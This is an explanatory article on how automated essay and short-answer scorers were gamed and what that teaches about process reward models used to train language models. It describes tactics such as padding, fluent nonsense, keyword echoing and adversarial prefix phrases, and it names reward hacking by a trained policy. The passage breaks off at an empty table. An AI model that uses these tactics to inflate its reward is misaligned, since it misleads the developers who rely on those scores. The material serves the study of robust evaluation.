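# Lessons from gaming automated essay and short-answer scorers for process reward models

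## What are automated scorers and process reward models, and how does each assign a score?

An automated scorer is a program that predicts the score trained human raters would give to a constructed response, which is an answer a test-taker writes or speaks instead of choosing from a list. Testing agencies adopted these programs because human marking is slow and expensive. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE, has used one called e-rater on essays since 1999.

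A process reward model, or PRM, similarly scores the output of a language model. Given a hard question, a language model often writes out its reasoning before it states an answer. A PRM scores each step of this written reasoning, which is called a reasoning trace. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers or to train the model that wrote them.

A score is supposed to measure some ability or quality, such as writing ability or the soundness of a piece of reasoning. Measurement researchers call this the construct. No program can measure writing ability directly, so scorers use proxies, which are features that tend to go with good writing, such as the length of an essay or the share of rare words in it. Gaming means raising a score by means unrelated to the construct. Measurement researchers use the more neutral phrase "construct-irrelevant response strategy". A student who pads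 an essay because long essays score well is gaming the scorer, while one who writes more because there is more to explain is not, even though the word count can be the same for both.

### Scoring essays

The earliest automated essay scorer was Project Essay Grade (PEG), which Ellis Page and colleagues began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964 and first reported in 1966. They chose to simulate the marks of human judges rather than analyse what an essay really contains, and were not much concerned with how judges reach their marks. Page coined two words for this distinction in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is what the computer measures in its place, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

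At least four teachers independently marked 272 essays by American school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the researchers wrote programs to measure thirty features that they guessed might correlate with the marks, including commas, spelling errors, average word length and the presence of a title. They then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights for these features that best predicted the teachers' marks. Some of the useful features seem odd measures of writing quality. The spread of word lengths within an essay had the strongest correlation with the marks (.53, where 1 is a perfect match), and essays with more apostrophes tended to get lower marks (−.23). The predictions from all thirty features combined had a correlation of .71 with the teachers' marks. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored order, so shuffling an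 essay's sentences would have changed almost none of its measurements.

By the mid-1990s Page was tuning a newer version on 1,014 essays from a teacher-licensing exam used in 33 states. Education Week (1995) used essay length to explain the method. Raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so length helps to predict the score.

ETS built e-rater on the same plan. Its first version used more than 60 features. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) described a second version with only ten, which they picked to match aspects of writing that a teacher would recognise.

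| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults of each kind, relative to the number of words |
| Organization | How close the essay comes to a five-paragraph plan: introduction, three main points with support, conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, according to a frequency index |
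| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's sample essays have the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of the top-scoring essays |

To compute a score, e-rater first standardises each feature. It subtracts the average value in a set of training essays and divides by the standard deviation, which puts error rates and word lengths on a common scale. The score is then

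score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

where each z is a standardised feature and each w is its weight. The constants a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a single human rater's. The weights can come from regression, as in PEG, or from the judgement of experts. Attali and Burstein fitted the model to more than 25,000 essays on 64 topics. Organization and development generally received the most weight. The two topic-vocabulary features, which come closest to measuring what an essay is about, received 15% on average.

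Researchers disagree about how much essay length affects these features. Attali and Burstein designed them to be relatively independent of length. But e-rater adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so a flawless 200-word essay gets an adjusted error rate of 1/200 and a flawless 400-word essay gets 1/400. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, a critique of essay scoring, the MIT writing specialist Perelman adds that two ETS researchers later found organization and development so closely tied to total word count that word count could replace both. Perelman concludes that such programs only count. This is close to right for the ten features, since none of them depends on whether a claim is true or whether a reason supports its conclusion.

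### Scoring short answers

Essay scorers of this family rate the quality of the writing, while short-answer scorers rate whether the response contains the correct content. If a science question asks why the Moon has phases, a clumsy but correct explanation should get full marks and an elegant but wrong one should get none. The program therefore needs something to compare the response with, such as an answer key or a set of answers that people have already marked.

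Page had sketched a version of this for essays on set subjects. A future program would break the student's text into elementary propositions, allow for synonyms, and count the matches with a master essay, which the computers of 1967 could not do. A later, less demanding method was latent semantic analysis, which estimates what words mean statistically from the words they appear with in a large body of text. Blood's *Automated Essay Scoring* describes how the Intelligent Essay Assessor uses this method to compare a candidate's essay with essays of known quality, disregarding word order entirely. This measures content more directly than counting commas does, but it is still a proxy, since a response can contain the right vocabulary without the right explanation.

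### Scoring a language model's steps

Suppose a language model receives a question q and writes the steps s₁ to sₙ. For each step a PRM returns

rᵢ = PRM(q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

which is the definition that Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, use. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. It depends on the question and on the trace up to and including step i, and on nothing that comes later. An outcome check, by contrast, looks only at whether the final answer is right.

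Process reward models score each step because a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school mathematics. When they trained a model directly against final answers, about 12% of its correct answers came with at least one faulty step. Their best process-based method cut this to 3.8%. However, a reward model trained only on final answers did about as well in some set-ups.

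A PRM is a language model with further training. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained theirs to predict a single label at the end of each step, and used the probability of the label "positive" as the score. Other PRMs write a short critique of the step before scoring it. Neither kind has a list of ten features that someone could inspect. Developers also choose the unit of scoring. Lightman and colleagues had the model that generated solutions put each step on its own line. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other developers merging neighbouring steps or scoring every token (a word or piece of a word).

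### Where the step labels come from

PEG learned from teachers' marks, and a PRM likewise needs steps that have already been marked. At first, people did the marking. Annotators working for Uesato and colleagues saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and identified the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it was labelled correct, and that step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. To make the most of the labellers' time, they mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM.

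*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with sampling. A language model continues the solution from a given step to a final answer several times, eight in the paper's experiments, and a program compares each answer with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1. This costs much less than human marking, but the PRM now learns to predict whether the model can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. A capable model sometimes recovers from a wrong step, so that step can receive a positive label. Wang and colleagues accepted this noise and found that the labels still trained a useful PRM.

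Labels can also come from another model's judgement. Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM to label data for smaller ones, counting a step as wrong when the large model gave a negative label a probability above 20%. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each solution repeatedly and takes a majority vote on every step, without human labels or known answers. Model judgement may well be a better automatic source than sampled continuations. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that it produces better training data. A smaller group of projects, covered in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), takes labels from formal verification software.

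### From many step scores to one

Comparing whole answers requires one score per trace, which the aggregation rule computes from the step scores. The right-hand column shows each rule's result for a trace whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9.

| Rule | Score for the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The lowest step score | 0.30 |
| Product | All step scores multiplied together | 0.19 |
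| Mean | The average step score | 0.73 |
| Sum | All step scores added together | 2.90 |
| Last step | The score of the final step alone | 0.90 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the minimum. Tiwari and colleagues chose the rule based on what each PRM learned to predict. They used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum for a Qwen model that locates the first error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a discounted sum, in which earlier steps count for less. The rule may hardly matter for choosing among finished answers. In Lightman and colleagues' test, the product led to 78.2% correct answers and the minimum to 77.6%. The rule matters more when a model trains against the score, because each rule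 favours a different way of laying out the steps.

### What developers do with the scores

That test used best-of-N selection, the simplest use of a PRM. A model writes N solutions to the same problem (1,860 in that test), and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. A PRM can also guide a model while it is still writing a solution. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this until the model gave an answer.

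The third use is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many attempts at each question, and a reward function scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward attempts less likely, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm doesn't take into account why an attempt earned its reward. An outcome check gives one score at the end of an attempt, while a PRM gives one after every step, so the algorithm has some indication of where the attempt went wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model Mistral-7B with step-by-step rewards, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

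Most of this early work was on mathematics, where final answers are easy to check. By 2026 researchers were applying step-level rewards to agents, language models that act through tools over many turns. *SCI-PRM* (2026) scores steps of scientific reasoning, including tool calls, for both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents trained with step scores did better on two benchmarks than agents trained on outcomes alone. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) mentions PRMs for agents that browse the web, and its own method gets step scores from a general-purpose model without training it for the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) surveys models that judge a robot's progress from images and video. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) bases step rewards for software-engineering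 agents on Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check, rather than on learned predictions.

It is harder to tell how much the largest developers rely on PRMs. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on outcomes only, and OpenAI has not published its recipe, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training agents with a reward for each whole attempt.

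### The structure they share

PEG, e-rater and a typical PRM are all built the same way. Developers gather texts, obtain a judge's marks for them, and fit a program that predicts marks from text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls a PRM a "learned" verifier for this reason, and contrasts it with a programmed check of whether a step meets a stated condition. The developers then use the program to mark new texts, whose writers may be applicants seeking a high mark to gain a university place. When the writer is a policy, training pushes it towards whatever scored well, and the result can look much the same. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's reward rises but the quality it stands for does not.

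The texts that people marked to train these scorers were mostly written without any pressure to score well on them. PEG's weights did not exist when the students wrote their 272 essays. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model whose solutions they labelled, although they favoured wrong solutions that the PRM had scored highly, which exposed it to some of its own mistakes. By 1995, Page and his co-author Petersen had listed the "defensive objection" among the standard objections to computer essay scoring, which is that the computer may succeed only as long as everyone writes in good faith.

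## How were automated essay scorers fooled?

ETS directly tested the defensive objection several years before it began using e-rater on the GRE, the admissions test for American graduate schools. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people who knew about writing or language to write essays that e-rater would misjudge. Critics later automated the same attack, and there is some evidence that test-takers and schoolchildren found their own tactics.

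### Experts try to trick e-rater

Twenty-seven people took part in the study, according to the researchers' summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014). They included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them how e-rater worked in general, which techniques it used and which cue words it looked for, so they knew much more than ordinary candidates would have.

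GRE candidates either take a position on a stated opinion (an "issue" question) or assess the logic of a short argument (an "argument" question). The researchers gave each participant two questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that e-rater would score lower, with reasons for expecting this. Participants submitted 63 essays. Two trained readers, who knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer intended, scored every essay on the GRE's six-point scale. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the readers' average.

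The two readers were within one point of each other on 92% of the trick essays, while e-rater was within one point of the readers on about 65%. In a companion study by the same team, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays in the normal way. In that study, two readers were within one point of each other 99% of the time, and e-rater was within one point of the readers 93% of the time. The trick essays therefore reduced agreement between readers somewhat, but reduced e-rater's agreement with readers far more. On the trick essays, the correlation between the two readers' scores was .82, while e-rater's correlations with them were .42 and .37.

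The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least one point and 3 by three points or more. Of 24 essays meant to score too low, only 10 did, which is hardly better than guessing. These counts slightly overstate the writers' success, since a difference of only half a point counted as success and could easily come from ordinary disagreement.

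Repetition produced the largest gaps. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph after slightly rewording the first sentence, replacing a few key words and reordering the remaining sentences. A copied paragraph keeps the original's vocabulary and cue words and makes the essay longer. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, describes another group of essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from the readers. Their writers used key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it instead of analysing it, as the task required. Rambling and illogical essays also did well if they contained relevant words and complex sentences.

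Raising and lowering scores probably differ because a writer can raise a score just by adding the proxies, but to lower one must write an essay that people admire and that lacks them. Good writing tends to contain the proxies, since a thoughtful essay on a hard question is usually fairly long, well organised and rich in vocabulary. NCTE reports that the essays with undeservedly low scores had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Brevity might also have lowered scores. Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, once ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early scorers, and it received only 2s and 3s.

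Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not score essays accurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. Later versions of e-rater flag repeated paragraphs and send the essay to a human reader. The study is small, and the essay writers chose the worst cases they could think of, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how often e-rater misjudged ordinary candidates. The study does show that a person with a short description of the scorer could usually get e-rater to overrate a bad essay, often by a wide margin.

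### The BABEL generator

In 2014 Les Perelman, the critic of essay scoring quoted earlier, worked with three undergraduates to build BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language), a program that writes such essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says that they built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. They based the design largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published for e-rater.

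A user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL returns an essay of about 500 words. It generates sentences at random from a set of grammatical patterns and fills them with long, rare words, some loosely related to the keywords. Certain phrases recur, such as "has not, and in all likelihood never will be." The result has paragraphs, transitions and varied sentences, but no meaning. E-rater gave a 6 to one essay that includes the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic."

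Perelman's team tried it on the four scoring engines they could get access to, and all four gave its essays high scores:

- e-rater, through a website where candidates pay to practise for the GRE
- My Access, a classroom version of a commercial scorer called IntelliMetric
- LightSide
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online-course provider edX

They could not test the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which compares essays by their vocabulary. In 2012 a New York Times reporter asked its owner, Pearson, to give Perelman access, and Pearson refused because Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work. BABEL's success is therefore little evidence about scorers of that type.

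The fullest results are for e-rater. Perelman submitted 19 pairs of essays to the practice site, each with one issue essay and one argument essay. To make longer essays, he generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6, and 16 of them got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to e-rater's limit of 1,000. This suggests that length matters, as Perelman argues, but he gives no lengths for the other 22 essays, so we can't compare long essays with short ones. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* page also quotes written feedback from the site that praised nonsense for "connecting ideas logically".

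E-rater's weighted sum explains most of this. An essay full of rare words gains points for vocabulary whether or not the words make sense together, and no feature for meaning can take those points away. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, add that the formula uses only the value of each feature, not how unusual that value is. When they compared BABEL essays with real students' essays that had similar e-rater scores, the two groups did not overlap on the measure of vocabulary sophistication. A human reader might find such an essay suspicious, but in a weighted sum the extreme value adds points.

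Researchers disagree about how grammatical the nonsense essays are. Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, call them syntactically well formed. Perelman points to obvious mistakes that e-rater overlooked, such as "a affirmation". In research he cites, the classroom version of e-rater found only about 25% of preposition errors and about 40% of article errors. The essays may score well partly because they are fairly grammatical and partly because e-rater misses many of their errors.

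### ETS's reply and Perelman's answer

Cahill and colleagues confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks, though its scores were still much higher than the essays deserved. On an English proficiency test task that asks candidates to summarise and compare two sources, the scores did not change at all, and Perelman notes that almost all of them were 5s.

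They responded that BABEL is an extreme case, because no student is likely to write such incoherent text in an exam. When they ran a detector for BABEL text on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than 100, and human markers had given nearly all of those the lowest score or judged them unscorable. An earlier ETS paper, reprinted by Wendler and Bridgeman, conceded that "clever nonsense" can fool these systems, but argued that the criticism assumes no human reader is involved.

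How much protection the human reader gives depends on whether the machine's score counts towards the final mark. ETS's descriptions of the GRE differ on this. The 2014 compendium describes a check score, which is used only to decide whether a second person should read the essay, so the final mark comes from people alone. The March 2020 ETS web page that Perelman quotes describes averaging the human and machine scores when they closely agree. Under that rule, nonsense would still gain little, because a competent reader would give it a very low mark and the two scores would not agree. A merely padded essay could gain more, because a reader might overrate it too.

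Perelman agrees that no candidate could use BABEL in an exam, so he calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He built the program to show what e-rater rewards. He argues that students can get some of the same reward by memorising rare words and inflating their prose, and that test-preparation companies teach them to do so. A detector trained on pure nonsense would miss an essay that mixes these habits with ordinary sentences. Cahill and colleagues accept part of this, saying that BABEL essays may be easier to catch than essays that are only partly nonsense.

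The best test of the milder tactic favours ETS. Bejar and colleagues, also at ETS, took real GRE essays and replaced up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might do. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. This is fair, since a well-coached candidate could probably manage more than ten, though far less than a whole essay of them. On this evidence, adding a few rare words usually gains nothing, while adding a very large number gains a lot. The amounts that matter most for real exams lie somewhere in between.

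### Did real candidates game the scorers?

Candidates used formulas before machines marked their essays. Perelman recounts a case at Brooklyn College that Kenneth Bruffee described in 1983. Readers of a placement test found a batch of papers that used the same connecting words ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. They saw at once that the students had been coached. Measurement researchers call such reusable wording shell text. It fits essays on almost any subject and gives an impression of structure without contributing to the argument. Competent writers use connecting words too, so shell text is a matter of degree.

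The most discussed evidence from the GRE concerns candidates in mainland China. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups, but on issue essays from mainland China, e-rater averaged 3.74 and human raters 3.29. Perelman quotes the difference as d = 0.60, or 0.6 of a standard deviation, and describes it as more than half a point, but it was 0.45 points on the six-point scale.

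Ramineni, Williamson and Weng later found a similar gap in issue essays from 2009 and 2010, in an analysis summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman. The gap did not appear in other parts of East Asia.

| Where candidates took the test | Human average | E-rater average | E-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
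| South Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |

Bridgeman and colleagues suggested that memorised text caused the gap. Coaching schools in mainland China, they wrote, encourage students to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatically correct prose. Human raters mark such a passage down if it is slightly off topic, while e-rater gives credit for its grammar and structure. Consistent with this, Taiwan has the same main language but shows no gap, which points to a difference in preparation. The gap was also smaller on argument essays, where generic text is harder to use because candidates must discuss a particular argument. But the explanation was a hypothesis about a difference in average scores, and the researchers had not counted memorised passages to show that they accounted for it.

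Ramineni and colleagues looked for other causes and found that candidates from mainland China wrote longer issue essays than candidates as a whole, with more sophisticated vocabulary and higher organization scores, but made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Expert raters then re-marked 90 of the issue essays on which e-rater and the human raters had differed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study by Ramineni and Williamson that also found that e-rater marked language less severely than human raters did.

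Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, under which a serious fault can limit the mark whatever else the essay does well. In e-rater's weighted sum, length and vocabulary can make up for any number of mistakes. A candidate who writes a long, ambitious and error-filled essay could therefore score higher with e-rater than with a person, without trying to game the scorer.

Perelman's other explanation is that e-rater misses many of the article errors Mandarin speakers make. This can't fully explain the gap, because Mandarin speakers in Taiwan would benefit in the same way. The high error rate also counts against the simplest version of the memorisation theory, since grammatically correct memorised text should lower it. But the two explanations could both be true, because an essay with a polished memorised introduction and conclusion around the candidate's own weaker sentences would be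 long, well organised and full of errors. Memorised text probably contributed to the gap, but the published figures don't show how much.

Human and machine scores can differ without any gaming. On argument essays, African American candidates averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. Gaming wouldn't explain this gap, because its purpose is to raise the machine score. Perelman attributes the gap to non-standard verb forms, which are common in African American varieties of English and which e-rater detects well and penalises more than human raters do. If so, e-rater could lower one group's scores and raise another's because it detects some kinds of errors better than others.

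ETS began to attach specific instructions to each GRE question, such as to examine the argument's unstated assumptions, partly to discourage generic memorised answers. It also developed software to find essays that closely resemble another candidate's.

### Keyword lists at Edgenuity

Clearer evidence of deliberate gaming comes from American schools in 2020, when many pupils were studying online because of the pandemic. Edgenuity sold online courses with automatically marked short-answer questions. More than 20,000 schools were using Edgenuity, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, which summarises a report by Monica Chin in The Verge.

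For certain questions, the scorer gave 0% to an answer with none of the expected keywords and 100% to an answer with at least one. For others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer included. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) attributes this description to a website, apparently the company's own.

Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, worked out how to fool a grading program after her son received 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history homework. The Independent reported that she told the story on Twitter. She looked at the correct answers, which the program displayed afterwards, and guessed that it was searching for keywords. From then on, her son wrote two full sentences followed by a list of any words that might be relevant. Techdirt quotes her as saying that the list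 for a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location included "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India". Simmons said he then got 100% on every assignment. Other pupils found they could get full marks by copying the question into the answer box.

The evidence is one family's account and scattered reports from others, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested the program systematically. But if the description of the marking rule is accurate, the results are entirely predictable. Edgenuity's program was also far cruder than e-rater, so the case is better evidence of how quickly ordinary users find a simple weakness than of what a sophisticated scorer would miss. Simmons and her son worked out the weakness from a few marks and the displayed answers, whereas the participants in the ETS study had a description of the scorer.

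Edgenuity replied that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" teachers' grading, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020). Short answers were also only a small part of pupils' work. The blog criticises the more general defence that scorers work properly if people write in good faith. It argues that if a program cannot read answers in good faith, pupils soon learn that there is no point in writing them in good faith. This seems right for a case like Edgenuity's, where a list of words scored higher than a child's honest attempt.

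### Four kinds of tactic

The tactics fall into four kinds, according to what the writer adds and which proxy it raises.

| Tactic | What the writer does | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds length without content, for example by repeating paragraphs | Human raters tended to give longer essays higher marks, so the scorer learned to do the same |
| Fluent nonsense | Puts rare words into sentences that look well formed but mean nothing | Vocabulary and sentence features don't depend on meaning |
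| Echoing the question | Copies the question's wording or lists words connected with its topic | Topic-vocabulary features and keyword rules count matching words |
| Stock phrases | Uses memorised connecting words, sentences or whole passages that fit many topics | The text is fluent and appears organised |

One answer can combine several of these tricks. Perelman's longest BABEL essays were padded nonsense built on stock phrases, with keywords from the question added. Simmons's son began with two sentences that were a real attempt at an answer, then added words related to the topic.

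The evidence that real test-takers used each kind varies. Pupils on Edgenuity certainly echoed the question, and students at Brooklyn College certainly used stock phrases, although people were marking their essays. Padding is harder to prove because an essay may be long for good reasons. The extra length of the essays from mainland China could reflect memorised text, diligence or both. Complete nonsense of the BABEL kind almost never appears in real exams, where a candidate who wrote it would be relying on no person reading the essay.

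## Are scorers that check content, or that use language models, harder to fool?

Short-answer scorers ought to be harder to fool than e-rater because they grade content instead of writing quality. This also makes them more similar to process reward models than essay scorers are, since a step's score should depend on whether the step is correct, not on how well it is written.

The short-answer scorers of around 2020 nevertheless gave marks to a lot of nonsense. Among newer scorers that use large language models, at least one resists padding well, but several leading models, acting as judges, have accepted answers with no content. How hard a scorer is to fool seems to depend more on how developers use a language model than on whether they use one.

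### Nonsense that earned marks

*Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether short-answer scorers could reject answers with no real content. Two of the researchers worked at ETS, including Aoife Cahill, who had earlier helped build the BABEL detector.

They trained two scorers on a public set of about 17,000 marked student answers to ten questions in chemistry, biology, physics and English. One question asks how pandas resemble koalas and how both differ from pythons. The simpler scorer learned which short sequences of letters and words go with high marks. Letter sequences help it cope with bad spelling, since "bambboo" shares most of its letter pairs with "bamboo". The other scorer, a neural network, agreed more closely with human markers on real answers. It scored 0.77 against the simpler scorer's 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement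 and 0 is chance.

The researchers then generated 25,000 wrong answers, 1,000 by each of 25 methods. The methods fall into five groups:

- random letters or random words
- letters and words sampled in proportion to how often they occur, either in general English or in real answers to the same questions
- lists of nouns connected with the question
- correct answers with the words shuffled
- fluent text by GPT-2, an early language model, continuing the first few words of a real answer

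An answer counted as accepted if it got any marks. On average, the simpler scorer accepted about 23% of the wrong answers and the neural network about 47%. The network accepted more of every kind of nonsense, although it was better at scoring honest answers.

Nonsense made from the vocabulary of real answers fooled both scorers more often than nonsense made from general English. Lists of relevant words fooled Edgenuity's scorer in a similar way. Up to 60% of the shuffled answers got marks. A shuffled answer contains every word of a correct one, so a scorer that relies mainly on which words appear has little basis for rejecting it.

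More surprisingly, each scorer had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers, and the string in the paper's title got full marks. Ding and colleagues could trace the cause in the simpler scorer. On that chemistry question, letter pairs such as "kg" were associated with high marks in the training answers, partly because "kg" is a useful word in its own right, so the pair earned credit even in gibberish. The pair is a proxy, as essay length is, but the program found it among thousands of candidate features without anyone choosing it.

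Ding and colleagues tried several defences. When they removed single words and letter sequences from the simpler scorer's features, it rejected almost all of most kinds of nonsense. But it became worse at marking real answers, and this change would most hurt students who know the content but spell badly. The best compromise was to add 1,000 shuffled answers to the training data, marked as wrong. This also improved rejection of the other kinds of nonsense and reduced accuracy on real answers the least, but some nonsense still got through. They also tried a separate filter for answers made mostly of non-words, which wrongly flagged about 3.6% of real answers.

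Few students would hand in random letters, and the researchers describe these inputs as a worst case. The shuffled answers and noun lists are closer to what a student who half remembers a lesson might write.

### Phrases that turn a wrong answer into a right one

Also in 2020, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing attacked a more advanced grader in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*. It was a copy of a system based on BERT, a language model that learns from large amounts of text and can then be trained further for a particular task. The grader compared a student's answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or contradictory. The original system's developers had claimed that it outperformed human graders.

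Filighera and colleagues used a program to search for short phrases that would make the grader accept wrong answers when added to the start of those answers. The program starts with an arbitrary phrase, replaces its words one at a time with whichever ones push the grader furthest towards "correct", and repeats. It needs access to the grader's internals. They ran the search on questions about electricity and tested the best phrases on a different set of science questions.

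| Questions in the test | Wrong answers accepted without a phrase | Wrong answers accepted with the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with marked answers in the training data | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| New questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| New subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% |

If a grader accepts 37.5% of wrong answers, a student who knows a fifth of the material can expect to score 50%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The phrases worked even better on a second copy of the grader, where the best one got half of the wrong answers to new questions accepted, so a student could expect to pass that exam without getting anything right.

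Even with no phrase, the first grader accepted more than a quarter of wrong answers to new questions, and the phrase added about ten percentage points, so much of the problem is ordinary inaccuracy. Many of the answers whose grade changed from wrong to right also showed some vague knowledge of the topic. The phrases carried over from one set of questions to another, which is good evidence that keeping exam questions secret is not enough. The evidence is weaker for Filighera and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the grader secret is no protection. They reason that an attacker can find phrases using a substitute grader, but their second grader came from the same training recipe and data as the first.

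A strange phrase in front of every answer would also be easy for a teacher to spot. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which Filighera's group made less obvious changes, inserting adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers where they sound natural. This lowered the accuracy of BERT and T5, another language model of that generation, by 10 to 22 percentage points. People found the altered answers less natural but were not significantly more likely to suspect cheating.

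### Neural essay scorers and the return of padding

Essay scoring changed in the same way, as researchers replaced hand-picked features with neural networks fitted to human marks. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested four scorers that used neural networks and a fifth, EASE, which was one of the engines that BABEL had fooled. They added material such as song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences and false statements to real school essays, up to a quarter of the essay's length.

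The automated scores hardly fell, and adding unrelated material raised them on average. The 200 people who marked the altered essays took off about three or four points on a ten-point scale. The scorers' changes ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of about two, depending on the alteration. The developers of one of the five scorers had even included irrelevant essays and essays with reordered paragraphs in its training data to make it more robust.

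*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) suggests why. It examined several neural scorers and found that they treated an essay as a "bag of words", a collection in which order and connection hardly matter. If so, a network can be far more complex than e-rater's weighted sum and still miss an essay's argument.

Padding still worked in 2025. Ravindran and Choi appended a copy of each essay to itself. The score lift, meaning the average change in score after this edit, was 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Their scorer was transformer-based, using the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots. Copying paragraphs was also the most successful trick in ETS's e-rater study, published 24 years earlier.

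### A scorer that resists padding

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report Ravindran and Choi's result but found the opposite with a different kind of scorer. Their test measures personal and professional skills such as collaboration, not spelling, grammar or style. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends leading a group project who disagree about a strict schedule, and write a few sentences on how they would handle it.

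The scorer first uses language models from the GPT-5 family to look for features of the skill being scored, such as a suggestion for resolving the disagreement. It then uses a regression to combine these features into a score from 1 to 5. The developers built it from 26,571 responses that trained people had rated.

Walsh and Ivan picked 545 responses, spread across all 30 questions and the whole range of scores, then altered them and scored them again. In the table, d is Cohen's d, the change in standard deviations. The original responses averaged 3.11.

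| Change to the response | New average | Score lift | d |
|---|---|---|---|
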